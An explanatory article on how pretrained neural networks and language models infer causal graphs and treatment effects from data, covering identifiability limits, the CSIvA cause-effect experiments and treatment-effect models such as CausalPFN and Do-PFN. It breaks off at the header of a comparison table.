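# The reliability of in-context causal inference in science

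## What it means for a model to infer causes in context

In-context causal inference means using a trained model, without changing its weights, to infer from a new dataset what causes what or how large an effect is. Most models built for this are neural networks trained on very large numbers of simulated datasets, where the true causes are known because a program set them. People now also ask language models the same questions in words. Judging the answers requires some knowledge of causal statistics and a little Bayesian inference.

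### A drug, a risk and a third variable

In 2002, a randomized trial found a higher risk of heart disease in women taking hormone therapy after menopause, though for years the therapy had appeared to lower that risk. Suissa (2012), in *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, cites a 1998 pooling of observational studies in which women on estrogen alone had 0.70 times the coronary risk of other women, and women on estrogen with progestin had 0.66 times the risk. The trial, the Women's Health Initiative, randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to the combined therapy or a placebo. Women on the therapy developed heart disease at 1.29 times the placebo rate.

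Women in the observational studies chose whether to take hormone therapy, and those who chose it may have differed from the rest in ways that affect the heart. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* mentions one study whose results came close to those of the trials once it adjusted for socioeconomic status. Suissa attributes much of the discrepancy with the trials to how researchers counted time. In his example, a study of inhaled steroids for lung disease counted patients as users from the day they left hospital if they filled a prescription within 90 days, and counted anyone who died before filling one as a non-user. In Suissa's rounded figures, the death rate among users was 0.71 times that of non-users, and moving the 1,500 person-years before the first prescription to the non-user side brought the ratio to exactly 1. Most of the trial's participants started therapy long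 after menopause, according to *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, and younger women may face a different risk.

The same gap opened again recently over semaglutide, the weight-loss drug. Patient records link drugs of its class to less dementia, as Gray (2026) reported in *Popular GLP-1 weight loss drugs linked to potential effects on brain health*, yet two randomized trials with 3,808 participants found no slowing of early Alzheimer's disease over 104 weeks, according to *AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer's disease*. (Everyone in those trials already had symptoms, so prevention remains an open question.)

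A toy version of the hormone question shows how a harmful drug can look protective. The numbers are invented. Let $X$ be 1 for a well-off woman, $T$ be 1 if she takes the therapy and $Y$ be 1 if she develops heart disease within ten years:

- $X = 1$ if $U_1 < 0.5$
- $T = 1$ if $U_2 < 0.2 + 0.6X$
- $Y = 1$ if $U_3 < 0.12 - 0.08X + 0.01T$

The $U$s are noise, independent random numbers between 0 and 1 that stand for everything else that affects the variables. A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations like this one, which generates each variable from its direct causes and noise. Its causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops. In this example, the arrows are $X \to T$, $X \to Y$ and $T \to Y$.

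In this world, 6.6% of women on therapy get heart disease, compared with 10.4% of women not on it, a risk ratio of 0.63. The therapy looks protective only because well-off women take it more often. An intervention sets a variable from outside, as an experiment does. Here it replaces the equation for $T$ with $T = 1$ for everyone, which gives a risk of 9%, or with $T = 0$, which gives 8%. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean difference in outcome between treating everyone and treating no one, which in this case is one percentage point of harm.

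If the table has a column for $X$, an analyst can get the right answer by comparing well-off women with each other (5% against 4%) and the rest with each other (13% against 12%). If nobody recorded $X$, it is a hidden confounder, an unmeasured common cause of two measured variables. A second SCM without $X$ then fits the two remaining columns equally well, and in that SCM the therapy really does cut the risk by 3.8 points.

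That is a failure of identifiability. An effect is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data would leave only one possible answer. Formally, any two systems that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same observational data must also agree on the effect (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026, *Causal Foundation Models*). With $X$ in the table, the ATE is identifiable if there is no further hidden confounder and if some women of each kind take the drug and some don't. The data cannot confirm that there is no further hidden confounder, even with more rows or a better network.

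### Graphs that no amount of observation can separate

Causal discovery, inferring the causal graph from data, has a similar limit. Suppose a biologist measures the activity of three genes in many cells. Genes A and C are correlated, but the correlation disappears among cells with the same level of B. Three graphs predict this pattern: A → B → C, A ← B ← C, and A ← B → C. The graph A → B ← C, which has a collider at B (two arrows meeting head to head), predicts that A and C are uncorrelated overall but correlated among cells with the same level of B.

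*Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) shows why the first three graphs can't be told apart. By Bayes' rule, $P(a)P(b \mid a)$ and $P(b)P(a \mid b)$ both equal the joint probability, so any numbers that fit one graph can be converted into numbers that fit the others. The paper's theorem covers graphs of any size. Two graphs imply the same independencies exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two causes are not linked to each other. Such graphs are Markov equivalent, and together they form a Markov equivalence class. In the hormone example, all three variables are linked to each other, so there are no such colliders and all six ways of ordering the variables are equivalent. We can rule out "heart disease causes therapy" because the therapy came first.

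Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, counted Markov equivalence classes by computer. The 25 possible graphs on three variables fall into 11 classes, and with ten variables the average class holds fewer than four graphs. That average weights all graphs equally, and nearly all possible graphs are dense with arrows. For sparse graphs, the kind most scientists expect to find, Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* that the classes are exponentially large. A sparse graph tends to contain many separate pairs in which one variable has no causes and is the other's only cause. The arrow in each such pair can be reversed without changing any independence, so $k$ pairs give at least $2^k$ equivalent graphs. If hidden confounders are possible, the ambiguity is greater, because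 equivalent graphs can then differ even in which variables are linked.

There are two ways to tell whether A causes B or B causes A. The first is to intervene. *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning* (Lorch, Sussex and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a gene knockout, which sets a gene's transcription rate to zero. If B changes when a biologist silences A, then A directly or indirectly causes B. The second is to assume something about the form of the equations. For instance, linear equations with noise that does not follow a bell curve fit the data in only one direction. When their input is purely observational, pretrained causal models rely on this kind of assumption, which is built into the simulator that generates their training data.

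### Building a pretrained causal model

A pretrained causal model is a network that its developers train once, on many simulated datasets, and that then answers causal questions about a new dataset without further training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TabCausal*, describe the recipe for a model of that name that returns a graph:

1. A program draws a causal graph at random, then an equation and a noise distribution for each variable. The number of variables and the number of rows also change from draw to draw.
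2. The program runs the equations and fills a table. In some tables a share of the rows comes from interventions, and a marker on each cell records whether its value was set from outside.
3. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, takes the table as input and outputs a probability for every possible arrow. The program drew the graph, so the right answer is on file, and training nudges the weights towards it.
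4. After a great many rounds, each with a fresh system, the developers freeze the weights. A scientist's own table goes in and arrow probabilities come out, in a single forward pass.

For a model that returns an effect, step 3 needs a different target. To compute it, the program reruns the same equations with the treatment fixed, as Stith and colleagues explain. In the toy example, it would generate a table of women who chose for themselves whether to take the therapy, then rerun the system with $T = 1$ and with $T = 0$ and record the effect, +1 point. The network receives only the first table, since that is all a scientist will have. Real data cannot easily replace the simulator, because nobody observes the same woman both with and without the therapy.

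The training prior is the distribution of simulated systems used to train the model. Amortized inference does the heavy computation once, during training, so that each new dataset needs only a forward pass. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the general method for ordinary prediction and named the resulting model a prior-data fitted network (PFN). A PFN is a transformer trained on simulated datasets to approximate Bayesian prediction under its training prior.

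The word "Bayesian" rests on the training objective. Write $c$ for the true answer (a graph or an effect), $D$ for the dataset, $p$ for the simulator's distribution over both, and $q_\theta$ for the output of the network with weights $\theta$. Training minimizes the expected negative log probability of the true answer:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(c,D) \sim p}\left[-\log q_\theta(c \mid D)\right]$$

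Among the simulated systems that could have produced a dataset $D$, the answers follow the posterior $p(c \mid D)$. The average loss on that dataset is the entropy of the posterior, which does not depend on the weights, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior to $q_\theta$. This divergence measures the mismatch between the two distributions. It is never negative and is zero only when they are the same, so the loss is lowest when the network outputs the posterior. For example, if 70% of the simulated systems behind a table have A → B and 30% have B → A, an output of 0.7 for A → B gives an average loss of 0.61, while an overconfident 0.99 gives 1.39. Lorch and colleagues derived the same objective for graphs. The method is practical because it never requires computing the true posterior.

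The argument assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent the posterior and that training finds it. Müller and colleagues tested this on Gaussian processes, a family of smooth random functions for which the exact posterior can be computed, and found the network's means and intervals almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. That is encouraging, but a posterior over the causal graphs of twenty variables is much harder to approximate.

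Even a perfect network returns the posterior *under the training prior*. Suppose a simulator uses linear equations with bell-curve noise and makes any table as probable under A → B as under B → A. If it draws both graphs equally often, the correct probability for A → B is 0.5, however many rows the table has. If the developers drew A → B three times as often, the correct probability is 0.75, which a biologist could easily mistake for evidence from the data. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) makes the corresponding point about effects, that without identifiability the posterior may never concentrate around the true value.

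TabCausal and AVICI, the model of Lorch and colleagues, give each arrow its own probability, which doesn't show how the arrows depend on each other. If the three equivalent gene graphs are equally likely, B → A and B → C each have probability 2/3, and their reverses 1/3. A cutoff of one half then returns the graph A ← B → C, even though its probability is only 1/3. Dhir, Ashman and colleagues (2024), in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Bayesian Causal Discovery*, built a network that samples whole loop-free graphs to preserve the dependence between arrows.

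### Three things with one name

The term "in-context causal inference" covers tasks that have less in common than the name implies. Some numerical models return a causal graph, as AVICI, TabCausal and CSIvA (another early transformer for causal discovery) do. Others, including CausalPFN and Do-PFN, estimate the size of an effect after the user has chosen the treatment and outcome columns. Neither kind of model receives the variables' names, so both rely only on the columns of numbers and what they learned from the training prior.

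Language models, by contrast, may receive rows of data, a list of correlations, or just the names of the variables. Given the names "hormone therapy" and "heart disease", a language model can reproduce the finding of the 2002 trial without using any data. An answer based on names alone may be the best available for a settled question, but it is of little use for two genes that no one has studied together, and the two kinds of answer look alike to a reader.

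Scientists want these tools partly for speed. Stith and colleagues timed three pretrained effect models at 18, 31 and 115 seconds on ordinary processors, against roughly 900 to 2,700 seconds for conventional estimators with automatic tuning. Much of that gap exists because they allowed the tuner 900 seconds per component, and the conventional runtimes are almost exact multiples of 900. The timings also exclude pretraining, but a laboratory with five hundred small datasets can use the pretrained models without doing any pretraining or tuning of its own.

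Having fewer choices to make probably matters more than getting an answer in seconds. A conventional analysis requires someone to propose a causal mechanism, pick an estimator that suits it, tune that estimator, and start over for the next dataset. A pretrained model replaces these steps with a function call, which suits an automated pipeline or an AI agent (a language model that plans, runs code and acts on the results over many steps). But the function call does not include a check for identifiability unless someone adds one. Ma and colleagues use the network only for estimation and leave identifiability to the practitioner, who should use domain knowledge to establish it. In the hormone example, the practitioner would ask whether anyone recorded wealth.

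### Scoring the answers

Suppose the true graph is $X \to T$, $X \to Y$, $T \to Y$, and a model returns $X \to T$ and $Y \to T$. One of its two arrows is right (precision 1/2), and it has found one of the three true arrows (recall 1/3). F1 combines the two as $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$, which is 0.4 here on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of arrows to add, remove or reverse to reach the true graph. Here it is 2, because $Y \to T$ has to be reversed and $X \to Y$ added.

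F1 and SHD can disagree. If a true graph has 20 arrows and a model finds 15 of them along with 25 false ones, its F1 is 0.5 and its SHD is 30. An empty graph has a worse F1, 0, but a better SHD, 20. On one benchmark of observational data from Li and colleagues, an older search method called GIES had the best F1 and TabCausal the best SHD. Both scores also penalize a model for choosing the wrong graph from a Markov equivalence class. A model that returns A ← B ← C when the truth is A → B → C gets an F1 of 0, even though no method could tell the two graphs apart from independencies alone.

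Effect estimates are often judged by the coverage of their intervals, which is the share of cases in which an interval contains the true value. If developers simulate 100 tables with known effects and 81 of the model's 95% intervals contain the true value, coverage is 81% and the intervals are too narrow. Very wide intervals would have high coverage but be useless, so width has to be reported alongside coverage. Even the exact posterior guarantees 95% coverage only on average over the training prior. Coverage could be 99% on simulated systems with little confounding and 91% on an equal number with a lot of it, and a scientist whose patients resemble the second group would get 91% coverage.

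## The CSIvA experiments on telling cause from effect

A pair of correlated variables is the simplest case for testing how much a pretrained causal model depends on its training prior. The graphs X → Y and Y → X are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same conditional independences, so a network that consistently identifies the right one must be using other clues to direction in the data. By 2015 statisticians knew of several such clues, each with its own algorithm and with assumptions that a scientist could not always check on a real dataset. In *Towards a Learning Theory of Cause-Effect Inference*, Lopez-Paz, Muandet and colleagues (2015) proposed training a classifier on many pairs of variables with known causal directions, so that it would learn the clues from examples. They expected this to "greatly reduce the need of explicitly crafting identifiability conditions a-priori".

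A year later, Lopez-Paz was more cautious in his thesis, *From Dependence to Causation* (2016). He wrote that learning replaces identifiability assumptions with learnability assumptions, and that some pairs of variables stay ambiguous either way. But later networks found the right graph on several simulated benchmarks, although their developers stated no assumptions about the equations, and nobody had a good explanation for this. Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues looked for one in *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers* (2024) by testing a single network, CSIvA, in about a million runs.

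*Learning to Induce Causal Structure* (Ke, Chiappa and colleagues, 2022) introduced CSIvA (causal structure induction via attention), a transformer whose layers alternate between relating the columns within a row and the rows within a column. A second transformer then writes out the graph one possible arrow at a time, using its earlier answers as part of its input. With enough capacity, its output is also the posterior under the training prior.

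Ke and colleagues described CSIvA as robust to differences between training and test data. They systematically varied two such differences, the number of arrows and a parameter that controls how uneven a discrete variable's probabilities are. They also sampled tables from three published networks. On one of these, a protein signaling network with 17 true arrows, CSIvA made 5 errors and the next-best method made 9. All of these experiments involved interventions, and accuracy rose almost steadily as the share of interventional rows increased from 0 to 100%. Montagna and colleagues instead used no interventions, reduced the graph to one arrow, and varied the equations.

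### Equations that give away the direction

Without some restriction on the equations, the joint distribution of X and Y can't show which is the cause. Any joint distribution can be generated in the order X → Y by drawing X, then drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and using it to pick a quantile of Y among cases with that value of X. The random number is noise independent of X, so this is a valid SCM. Swapping X and Y gives an SCM for Y → X with the same joint distribution. Qiao, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove this impossibility theorem in *CDFM*, then introduce the Causal Discovery Foundation Model (CDFM), a pretrained causal model for much larger graphs.

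Theorists therefore restrict how the noise can enter. Montagna and colleagues used these classes, in all of which the noise $N$ is independent of the cause $X$:

- Linear non-Gaussian: $Y = aX + N$, with noise that does not follow a bell curve.
- Nonlinear additive noise: $Y = f(X) + N$, where $f$ is a curve.
- Post-nonlinear: $Y = g(f(X) + N)$, where $g$ is invertible. For example, $g$ could be the distortion of a measuring instrument.

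A restriction like this can reveal the direction. Suppose $X$ and $N$ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and $Y = X + N$. When $Y$ is 2, $X$ must be 1, but when $Y$ is 0, $X$ can be anything from −1 to 1. Because the spread of $X$ depends on $Y$, no equation of the form $X = g(Y) + \text{noise}$, with noise independent of $Y$, fits the data. An analyst who assumes additive noise can therefore conclude that $X$ is the cause. Without that assumption, the analyst can't tell the direction from the data, because the quantile recipe still supplies a valid model with $Y$ as the cause.

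### Familiar and unfamiliar systems

Montagna and colleagues trained each network on 15,000 simulated datasets of 1,500 points each. In the basic runs, all of a network's training datasets came from one class of equations with one noise distribution. The linear slopes had absolute values between 0.5 and 3, the nonlinear functions were small random neural networks, and the post-nonlinear systems cubed the result. Every column was standardized, which removes shortcuts that simulated data can contain. They trained three networks per setting and tested each on 1,500 new datasets. Because each dataset has only one arrow to predict, the average SHD equals the error rate, and random guessing gives an average of 0.5.

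On new datasets from the class it was trained on, CSIvA had an error rate near zero in most settings. This was about the same as the error rates of two conventional algorithms, DirectLiNGAM, which is designed for linear non-Gaussian systems, and NoGAM, which is designed for nonlinear additive-noise systems.

The researchers then kept the noise distribution and changed the mechanism, for instance by testing a network trained on linear data on nonlinear data. The error rate rose to roughly 0.5. When they kept the mechanism and changed the noise, some transfers worked and others didn't, and the researchers could not predict which would work. Drawing the curves from Gaussian processes instead of random neural networks gave similar results, except that the post-nonlinear networks generalized better to new noise.

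All three classes are identifiable, so the test tables contained information about the causal direction, but the networks failed to detect it. This can happen because the training loss penalizes wrong answers only on tables from the simulator and does not constrain the output for tables that the simulator would almost never produce.

Montagna and colleagues scored the chosen directions, so a scientist can't tell from an error rate of 0.5 how confident the network was. Its probabilities could have been close to 0.5, which would be harmless because anyone reading them would see that the network had no answer. They could also have been close to 0 and 1 but wrong half the time.

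### One distribution with two causal stories

Montagna and colleagues adapted an example from earlier work on additive noise to show why the choice of training systems matters so much. Let $X$ and $N$ be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided hump with density $e^{-x-e^{-x}}$, and let

$$Y = -X + N.$$

This is a linear non-Gaussian system, and no linear model with the arrow reversed fits it. A nonlinear one does. Let $Y$ follow a logistic distribution, which is symmetric and has density $e^{-y}/(1+e^{-y})^2$. Let $M$ be noise independent of $Y$ with density $e^{-2m-e^{-m}}$, and let

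$$X = \log(1+e^{-Y}) + M.$$

The joint density of the first system is the density of $X$ at $x$ times the density of $N$ at $y+x$. For the second it is the density of $Y$ at $y$ times the density of $M$ at $x - \log(1+e^{-y})$. Both products simplify to

$$p(x,y) = \exp\left(-2x - y - e^{-x}(1+e^{-y})\right).$$

At $x = y = 0$, for example, the first system gives 0.368 × 0.368 and the second gives 0.25 × 0.541, and both products equal 0.135. The systems differ only under interventions. If an experimenter raises $X$ by one unit, $Y$ falls by one unit in the first system and does not change in the second.

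A network trained only on tables from the linear system got the causal direction right on new tables from that system. A network trained only on the nonlinear system did equally well on new tables from the nonlinear system. A simple rule would be enough in each case. The $X$ column is lopsided and the $Y$ column is symmetric, so the network could pick the lopsided column as the cause in the linear system and the symmetric column in the nonlinear one. When Montagna and colleagues trained CSIvA on a 50:50 mixture of the two, the error rate was about 0.5, because $X$ causes $Y$ in half of the simulated systems that produce any such table and $Y$ causes $X$ in the other half.

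The two specialized networks therefore scored well without any evidence from the data about direction. Both systems produce tables with the same distribution, so a network that is always right about one must always be wrong about the other. DirectLiNGAM has this weakness too, and would answer X → Y in both cases. But anyone who picks DirectLiNGAM knows that it assumes linear relationships, whereas a pretrained model's corresponding assumption is in simulator code that few users will read.

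The coin flips depend on the 50:50 mixture, though. Montagna and colleagues suggest that without restrictions on the equations, the correct posterior would be split evenly between equivalent graphs, which is too strong as a general claim. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (Dhir, Power and van der Wilk, 2023) shows that a prior can favor one direction even when both directions could fit any dataset. Its priors draw the cause's distribution and the mechanism separately. To produce the Gumbel data with $Y$ as the cause, such a prior would have to draw the curve $\log(1+e^{-y})$ and, independently, the one noise distribution that goes with it. With $X$ as the cause, it would have to draw a straight line and the same textbook distribution twice. A broad simulator would probably generate the second combination far more often, so a network trained on its data should lean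 towards X → Y.

That lean assumes that simple formulas are more likely. Dhir and colleagues accept some probability of error in exchange for more flexible models, and they analyze how large that probability is both when the prior is correct and when it isn't. Even in a case that is unidentifiable in theory, a scientist can still get an answer that is better than chance, as long as nature's mechanisms resemble the simulator's.

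### Linear equations with Gaussian noise

No training mixture rescues the linear Gaussian case. Once both columns have unit variance, a system in which $X$ causes $Y$ is

$$Y = \rho X + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,N,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation and $X$ and $N$ are standard normal. Exchange $X$ and $Y$ and the joint distribution is the same. The table contains a correlation and nothing else, and a correlation has no direction. (If both noise terms have the same variance, the raw scales do reveal the direction, because the effect varies more than the cause. Standardizing erases that.)

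Montagna and colleagues trained networks on several mixtures of linear and nonlinear systems with Gaussian noise. All of the networks had an error rate of about 0.5 on linear Gaussian test data, although validation data showed that training had succeeded. A network trained only on linear Gaussian systems also had an error rate of about 0.5 on every identifiable class of system. Its training tables contained no trace of the causal direction, so it could not learn to detect the traces in the test tables.

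### Mixing the training systems

Training on mixtures of identifiable systems works much better. Montagna and colleagues divided the same total of 15,000 datasets among linear, nonlinear and post-nonlinear mechanisms, either two at a time or all three. On linear and nonlinear test data, the error rate fell to about 0.2, from about 0.5 for networks trained on a single wrong mechanism. On post-nonlinear data it fell further. Much of the remaining error seems to come from having fewer training datasets for each mechanism. With 15,000 datasets *per mechanism*, the mixed networks did about as well as networks trained only on the right one.

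Mixing six noise distributions brought the error rate below 0.1, except on noise from randomly generated distributions, where it was 0.2 for both linear and nonlinear mechanisms. Montagna and colleagues point out that covering the mechanisms is easier than covering the possible noise distributions, of which there are endlessly many. Several conventional algorithms, by contrast, allow any noise but only a narrow range of mechanisms.

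These tests do not show that a network trained on all three mechanisms can handle an unfamiliar one, because its training set covers every mechanism tested. The result does support the practical approach of putting as many identifiable systems as possible into the simulator and hoping that the scientist's system is close to one of them.

The Gumbel example shows a risk of that approach, because each of its two systems belongs to an identifiable class and the ambiguity appears only when the classes are combined. Such ambiguity is rare. In *On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model*, Zhang and Hyvärinen (2012) proved that, for smooth functions and densities, a post-nonlinear model can fit in both directions in only five situations. One is the linear Gaussian case, and the other four require noise from particular families of distributions with exponential tails. The Gumbel example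 belongs to one of these four. If $f$ is not invertible, as with a U-shaped response to a dose, the direction is always identifiable.

Montagna and colleagues express how rare ambiguous cases are by counting dimensions. For fixed functions and a fixed noise distribution, a distribution of the cause allows both directions only if the logarithm of its density (after a transformation, in the post-nonlinear case) satisfies a third-order differential equation. The solutions have three free constants, which a second condition reduces to two. Describing an arbitrary density takes infinitely many numbers, so the ambiguous densities are a negligible part of all possible densities.

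Ambiguous cases that are "negligible" in the theorem's sense are not necessarily unlikely in a laboratory. Sums of many small independent influences tend towards a bell curve, and many curved relationships look straight over the range measured. Both effects push real data towards the ambiguous linear Gaussian case. A system close to an ambiguous one is identifiable in principle, but identifying it may take far more rows of data than anyone has. The theorem also applies only within the additive-noise and post-nonlinear families, and only if there is no hidden confounder.

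Montagna and colleagues did test a network trained on mixed mechanisms and mixed noise, using 116 real cause-effect pairs with known directions, 102 from the Tübingen collection and 14 from three smaller datasets. The network matched or beat the single-mechanism networks and four conventional algorithms. The researchers advise caution about this result, which seems right, since one of the smaller datasets supplied only two pairs.

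### How far the findings carry over

The experiments cover one architecture, two variables and purely observational data. Montagna and colleagues argue that CSIvA can stand in for similar models because most of them approximate the same posterior. This argument holds for the ambiguous cases, since no network, however large, can infer the causal direction from a distribution that doesn't determine it. It may not hold for the failures on unseen mechanisms, where the data did determine the direction and a different network might have found it. The networks were also small by current standards. The whole project, including abandoned experiments, used 376 days of GPU time and cost €492. Results were similar with 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 training datasets, but that is a narrow range.

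More recent work suggests that broader training helps with unseen systems. *DAG-FM* (2026) describes a pretrained causal model and tests it on a type of graph, two noise distributions and a class of mechanisms that were missing from its training prior. DAG-FM beat the other pretrained models in every test. However, this only shows how the models rank, and DAG-FM could still have lost a good deal of accuracy on the unfamiliar data.

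Montagna and colleagues argue that if a transformer could orient a linear Gaussian graph with many variables, it could also orient each pair of variables in it, which their experiments rule out. They overlook colliders. In A → B ← C, the correlations among the three variables are enough to orient both arrows even when the data are linear and Gaussian, but the columns for A and B alone are not enough to orient the arrow between them.

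Qiao and colleagues tested this point, among others, on CDFM. They had pretrained it on simulated systems with 2 to 100 variables and many kinds of mechanisms, with hidden confounders in 15% of the training batches. For the identifiability tests, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each kind of system tested.

The first test used pairs of the form $y = x + bx^3 + n$, where $b$ sets how curved the relationship is. The values of $x$ and $n$ were drawn from a normal distribution, and their magnitudes were then raised to the power $q$, which changes the shape of both distributions. At $b = 0$ and $q = 1$, the system is linear and Gaussian, and accuracy was about 0.5. With $b$ held at 0, accuracy rose steeply to 1.00 as $q$ moved away from 1 in either direction. With $q$ held at 1, a $b$ of only 0.1 was enough for an accuracy of at least 0.97. The ambiguous region is therefore narrow,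 at least for a model trained on exactly this family of equations.

For the collider test, Qiao and colleagues used every distinct graph on five variables, with linear Gaussian equations and only 100 rows of data. They computed an upper bound on F1 by assuming perfect knowledge of the independencies and orienting the remaining arrows at random. CDFM's F1 rose with the number of colliders and came close to the bound. The F1 of PC, a conventional algorithm that tests for independencies one by one, also rose with the number of colliders, but it was lowered by errors in those tests, which are unreliable with so few rows.

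The last test added a hidden confounder to every pair and asked whether X caused Y, Y caused X, or neither, so guessing would be right a third of the time. When neither caused the other, accuracy was 0.86 at $q = 0.5$ and fell to 0.64 in the Gaussian case. When one did cause the other, accuracy peaked at 0.66, with very heavy-tailed noise. Qiao and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with theory. But the 0.64 in the Gaussian case needs another explanation, because the only information in a standardized Gaussian pair is its correlation. Either correlations of a certain strength were typical of simulated pairs in which neither variable caused the other, or the model tended to answer "neither".

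So the larger model stays within the same limits in these tests, but this is weaker support than it seems, for two reasons. First, the fine-tuned copies show what the architecture can learn, but a scientist would use the general model, which has not had that extra training. Second, no method can exceed an accuracy of 0.5 on linear Gaussian pairs, however confident its answers, so that score doesn't show that CDFM is cautious. The probability it assigns to each arrow would show whether it is.

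There is some reason to doubt that those probabilities are well calibrated. CSIvA's loss is lowest when the output equals the posterior, but CDFM's loss contains further terms, one of which penalizes probabilities near the decision threshold. That term still favors an output of 0.5 when the true probability is exactly 0.5, but otherwise it favors outputs further from 0.5 than the true probability. With a margin of 1 and a true probability of 0.7, for instance, the term on its own is lowest at an output of about 0.81.

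Qiao and colleagues also prove that, with enough data and capacity, CDFM recovers the true graph if no two graphs in its space of mechanisms can produce the same distribution. Their simulator doesn't seem to meet that condition, because it includes linear equations and Gaussian noise, as well as unrestricted probability tables for discrete variables, the family on which CDFM had its lowest F1 in their benchmark (0.37). A laboratory can test in an afternoon how such a model behaves when the data can't determine the causal direction, by simulating a few hundred linear Gaussian pairs and checking whether the arrow probabilities stay near 0.5.

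## Do-PFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM on estimating treatment effects

A scientist who wants to know how much a treatment changes an outcome usually knows the causal direction, because the treatment came first. The scientist still needs to know how much of the correlation comes from the treatment and how much from common causes. Three pretrained causal models from 2025 estimate the treatment's effect, and they differ mainly in what they assume about hidden confounders. CausalPFN assumes there are none, while Do-PFN was trained on a mixture of systems with and without them. With CausalFM, the scientist chooses a setting in which the effect is identifiable.

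### Three ways to deal with hidden confounders

Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) built the training systems in *CausalPFN* from tables, some synthetic and some from OpenML, a public collection of real datasets. A few columns serve as covariates, the measured characteristics of each person, and two others serve as that person's expected outcomes with and without treatment. A random function of the covariates sets each person's chance of treatment. No other variable influences who gets treated, so no training system has a hidden confounder.

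Statisticians call this the back-door setting. A back-door path goes from the treatment back against an arrow and reaches the outcome through a common cause. If the covariates block all such paths and everyone has some chance of getting either treatment, comparing people with the same covariates gives the effect, as comparing women of the same wealth did in the toy hormone example. Estimating the effect then becomes a kind of prediction. TabPFN, a PFN built for ordinary prediction, did surprisingly well in Balazadeh and colleagues' tests without any causal training.

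In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) drew random graphs of up to ten variables. Each variable is a weighted sum of its causes passed through a square, an S-shaped curve or a bent line, plus noise. Some graphs have hidden confounders, and some have mediators, which are variables on the path from treatment to outcome. Do-PFN takes an observational table and one person's pre-treatment characteristics and predicts the distribution of that person's outcome under an intervention. The estimated effect is the difference between the mean outcomes with and without treatment. The user doesn't need to supply a graph or choose any settings.

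Ma and colleagues object to mixing different causal settings in one training prior. Their framework, CausalFM, builds a separate prior for each of three settings. One is the back-door setting, and the other two allow a hidden confounder if the table contains a variable that compensates for it.

In the front-door setting, the data include a mediator that carries the treatment's whole effect and that the hidden confounder does not influence directly. Suppose nobody recorded wealth in the hormone example, but the therapy affects the heart only through a substance in the blood, and wealth affects the substance only through the therapy. If women on the therapy have 2 more units of the substance than other women, the therapy caused that difference. If each extra unit goes with 0.5 percentage points more heart disease among women with the same therapy status, the substance caused that increase,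 because holding therapy fixed blocks the path through wealth. In this simple case, the therapy's effect is the product of the two numbers, an increase of one percentage point in heart disease.

An instrumental variable changes who gets treated but has no other connection to the outcome. Suppose clinics mailed vouchers for the therapy to women chosen at random, and the vouchers raised uptake by 20 percentage points and heart disease by 0.2 percentage points. Dividing 0.2 by 0.20 again gives an effect of one percentage point. With an instrument, CausalFM also assumes that the hidden confounder shifts the outcome without changing the treatment's effect. The scientist has to judge whether the vouchers affected heart disease in some other way, for example by bringing women to a doctor more often.

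### How well they score

Testing these models requires known effects, so most of the data are at least partly simulated. Balazadeh and colleagues used 310 datasets: 100 versions of IHDP (real covariates from a program for infants, with simulated outcomes), 10 from the 2016 ACIC competition and 200 based on LaLonde's study of job training. The main score is the root mean squared error of the estimated conditional average treatment effect (CATE), the average effect among people with the same covariates.

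On IHDP, CausalPFN's average error was 0.58, while the next-best method's was 1.73. Its lead on the two LaLonde collections was much smaller (8.96 against 9.22, and 14.40 against 14.55, in thousands). Five conventional methods beat it on ACIC, but ACIC supplied only 10 of the 310 datasets, so it barely affected the average rank. CausalPFN had the best average rank, 2.30, followed at 3.57 by the T-learner, which fits separate prediction models to treated and untreated people. For the average effect over everyone, which many trials report, CausalPFN's rank of 4.45 was narrowly behind those of the T-learner and an old weighting method.

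Five marketing trials provided real outcomes. In one of them, a retailer had randomly sent 64,000 customers one of two advertising emails or no email. No one knows any customer's true effect, but a model can rank customers by predicted effect, and because the emails were assigned at random, researchers can check whether they worked better on the customers ranked highest. On samples of about 50,000 customers, CausalPFN had the best average score, 0.952 against 0.944 for the X-learner, a relative of the T-learner. Its scores dropped on the full tables, some of which had about a million rows. The trials show that the model can identify which people a treatment works for, but they provide little evidence about how it handles confounding, which randomization had already removed.

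Do-PFN takes 48 hours to train on one old graphics card. Robertson and colleagues tested it on six small graphs, with 100 simulated datasets for each. Some graphs had an observed confounder, an observed mediator, or a hidden confounder that makes the effect unidentifiable. Do-PFN estimated CATEs significantly better than the conventional methods. It was statistically tied with the best version of DoWhy, a software library that was given the true graph and fitted every equation in it.

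The test systems used the same three kinds of curve and the same distribution of weights as the training systems, though, so there was almost no simulator mismatch. The front-door case is also hard to interpret. In the September 2025 version, its printed equations repeat those of the back-door case, and the treatment has no effect on the outcome in either case. This is probably a misprint. Robertson and colleagues also used two real datasets, on smartphone sales and law school grades, with widely accepted causal graphs. The "true" effects there were DoWhy's own estimates from those graphs, so the test measured agreement between two methods.

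Ma and colleagues compared all three models. The table gives average CATE errors, where lower is better. CausalPFN has no entry in the last three rows because it does not handle those settings.

| Test | CausalFM | CausalPFN | Do-PFN | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
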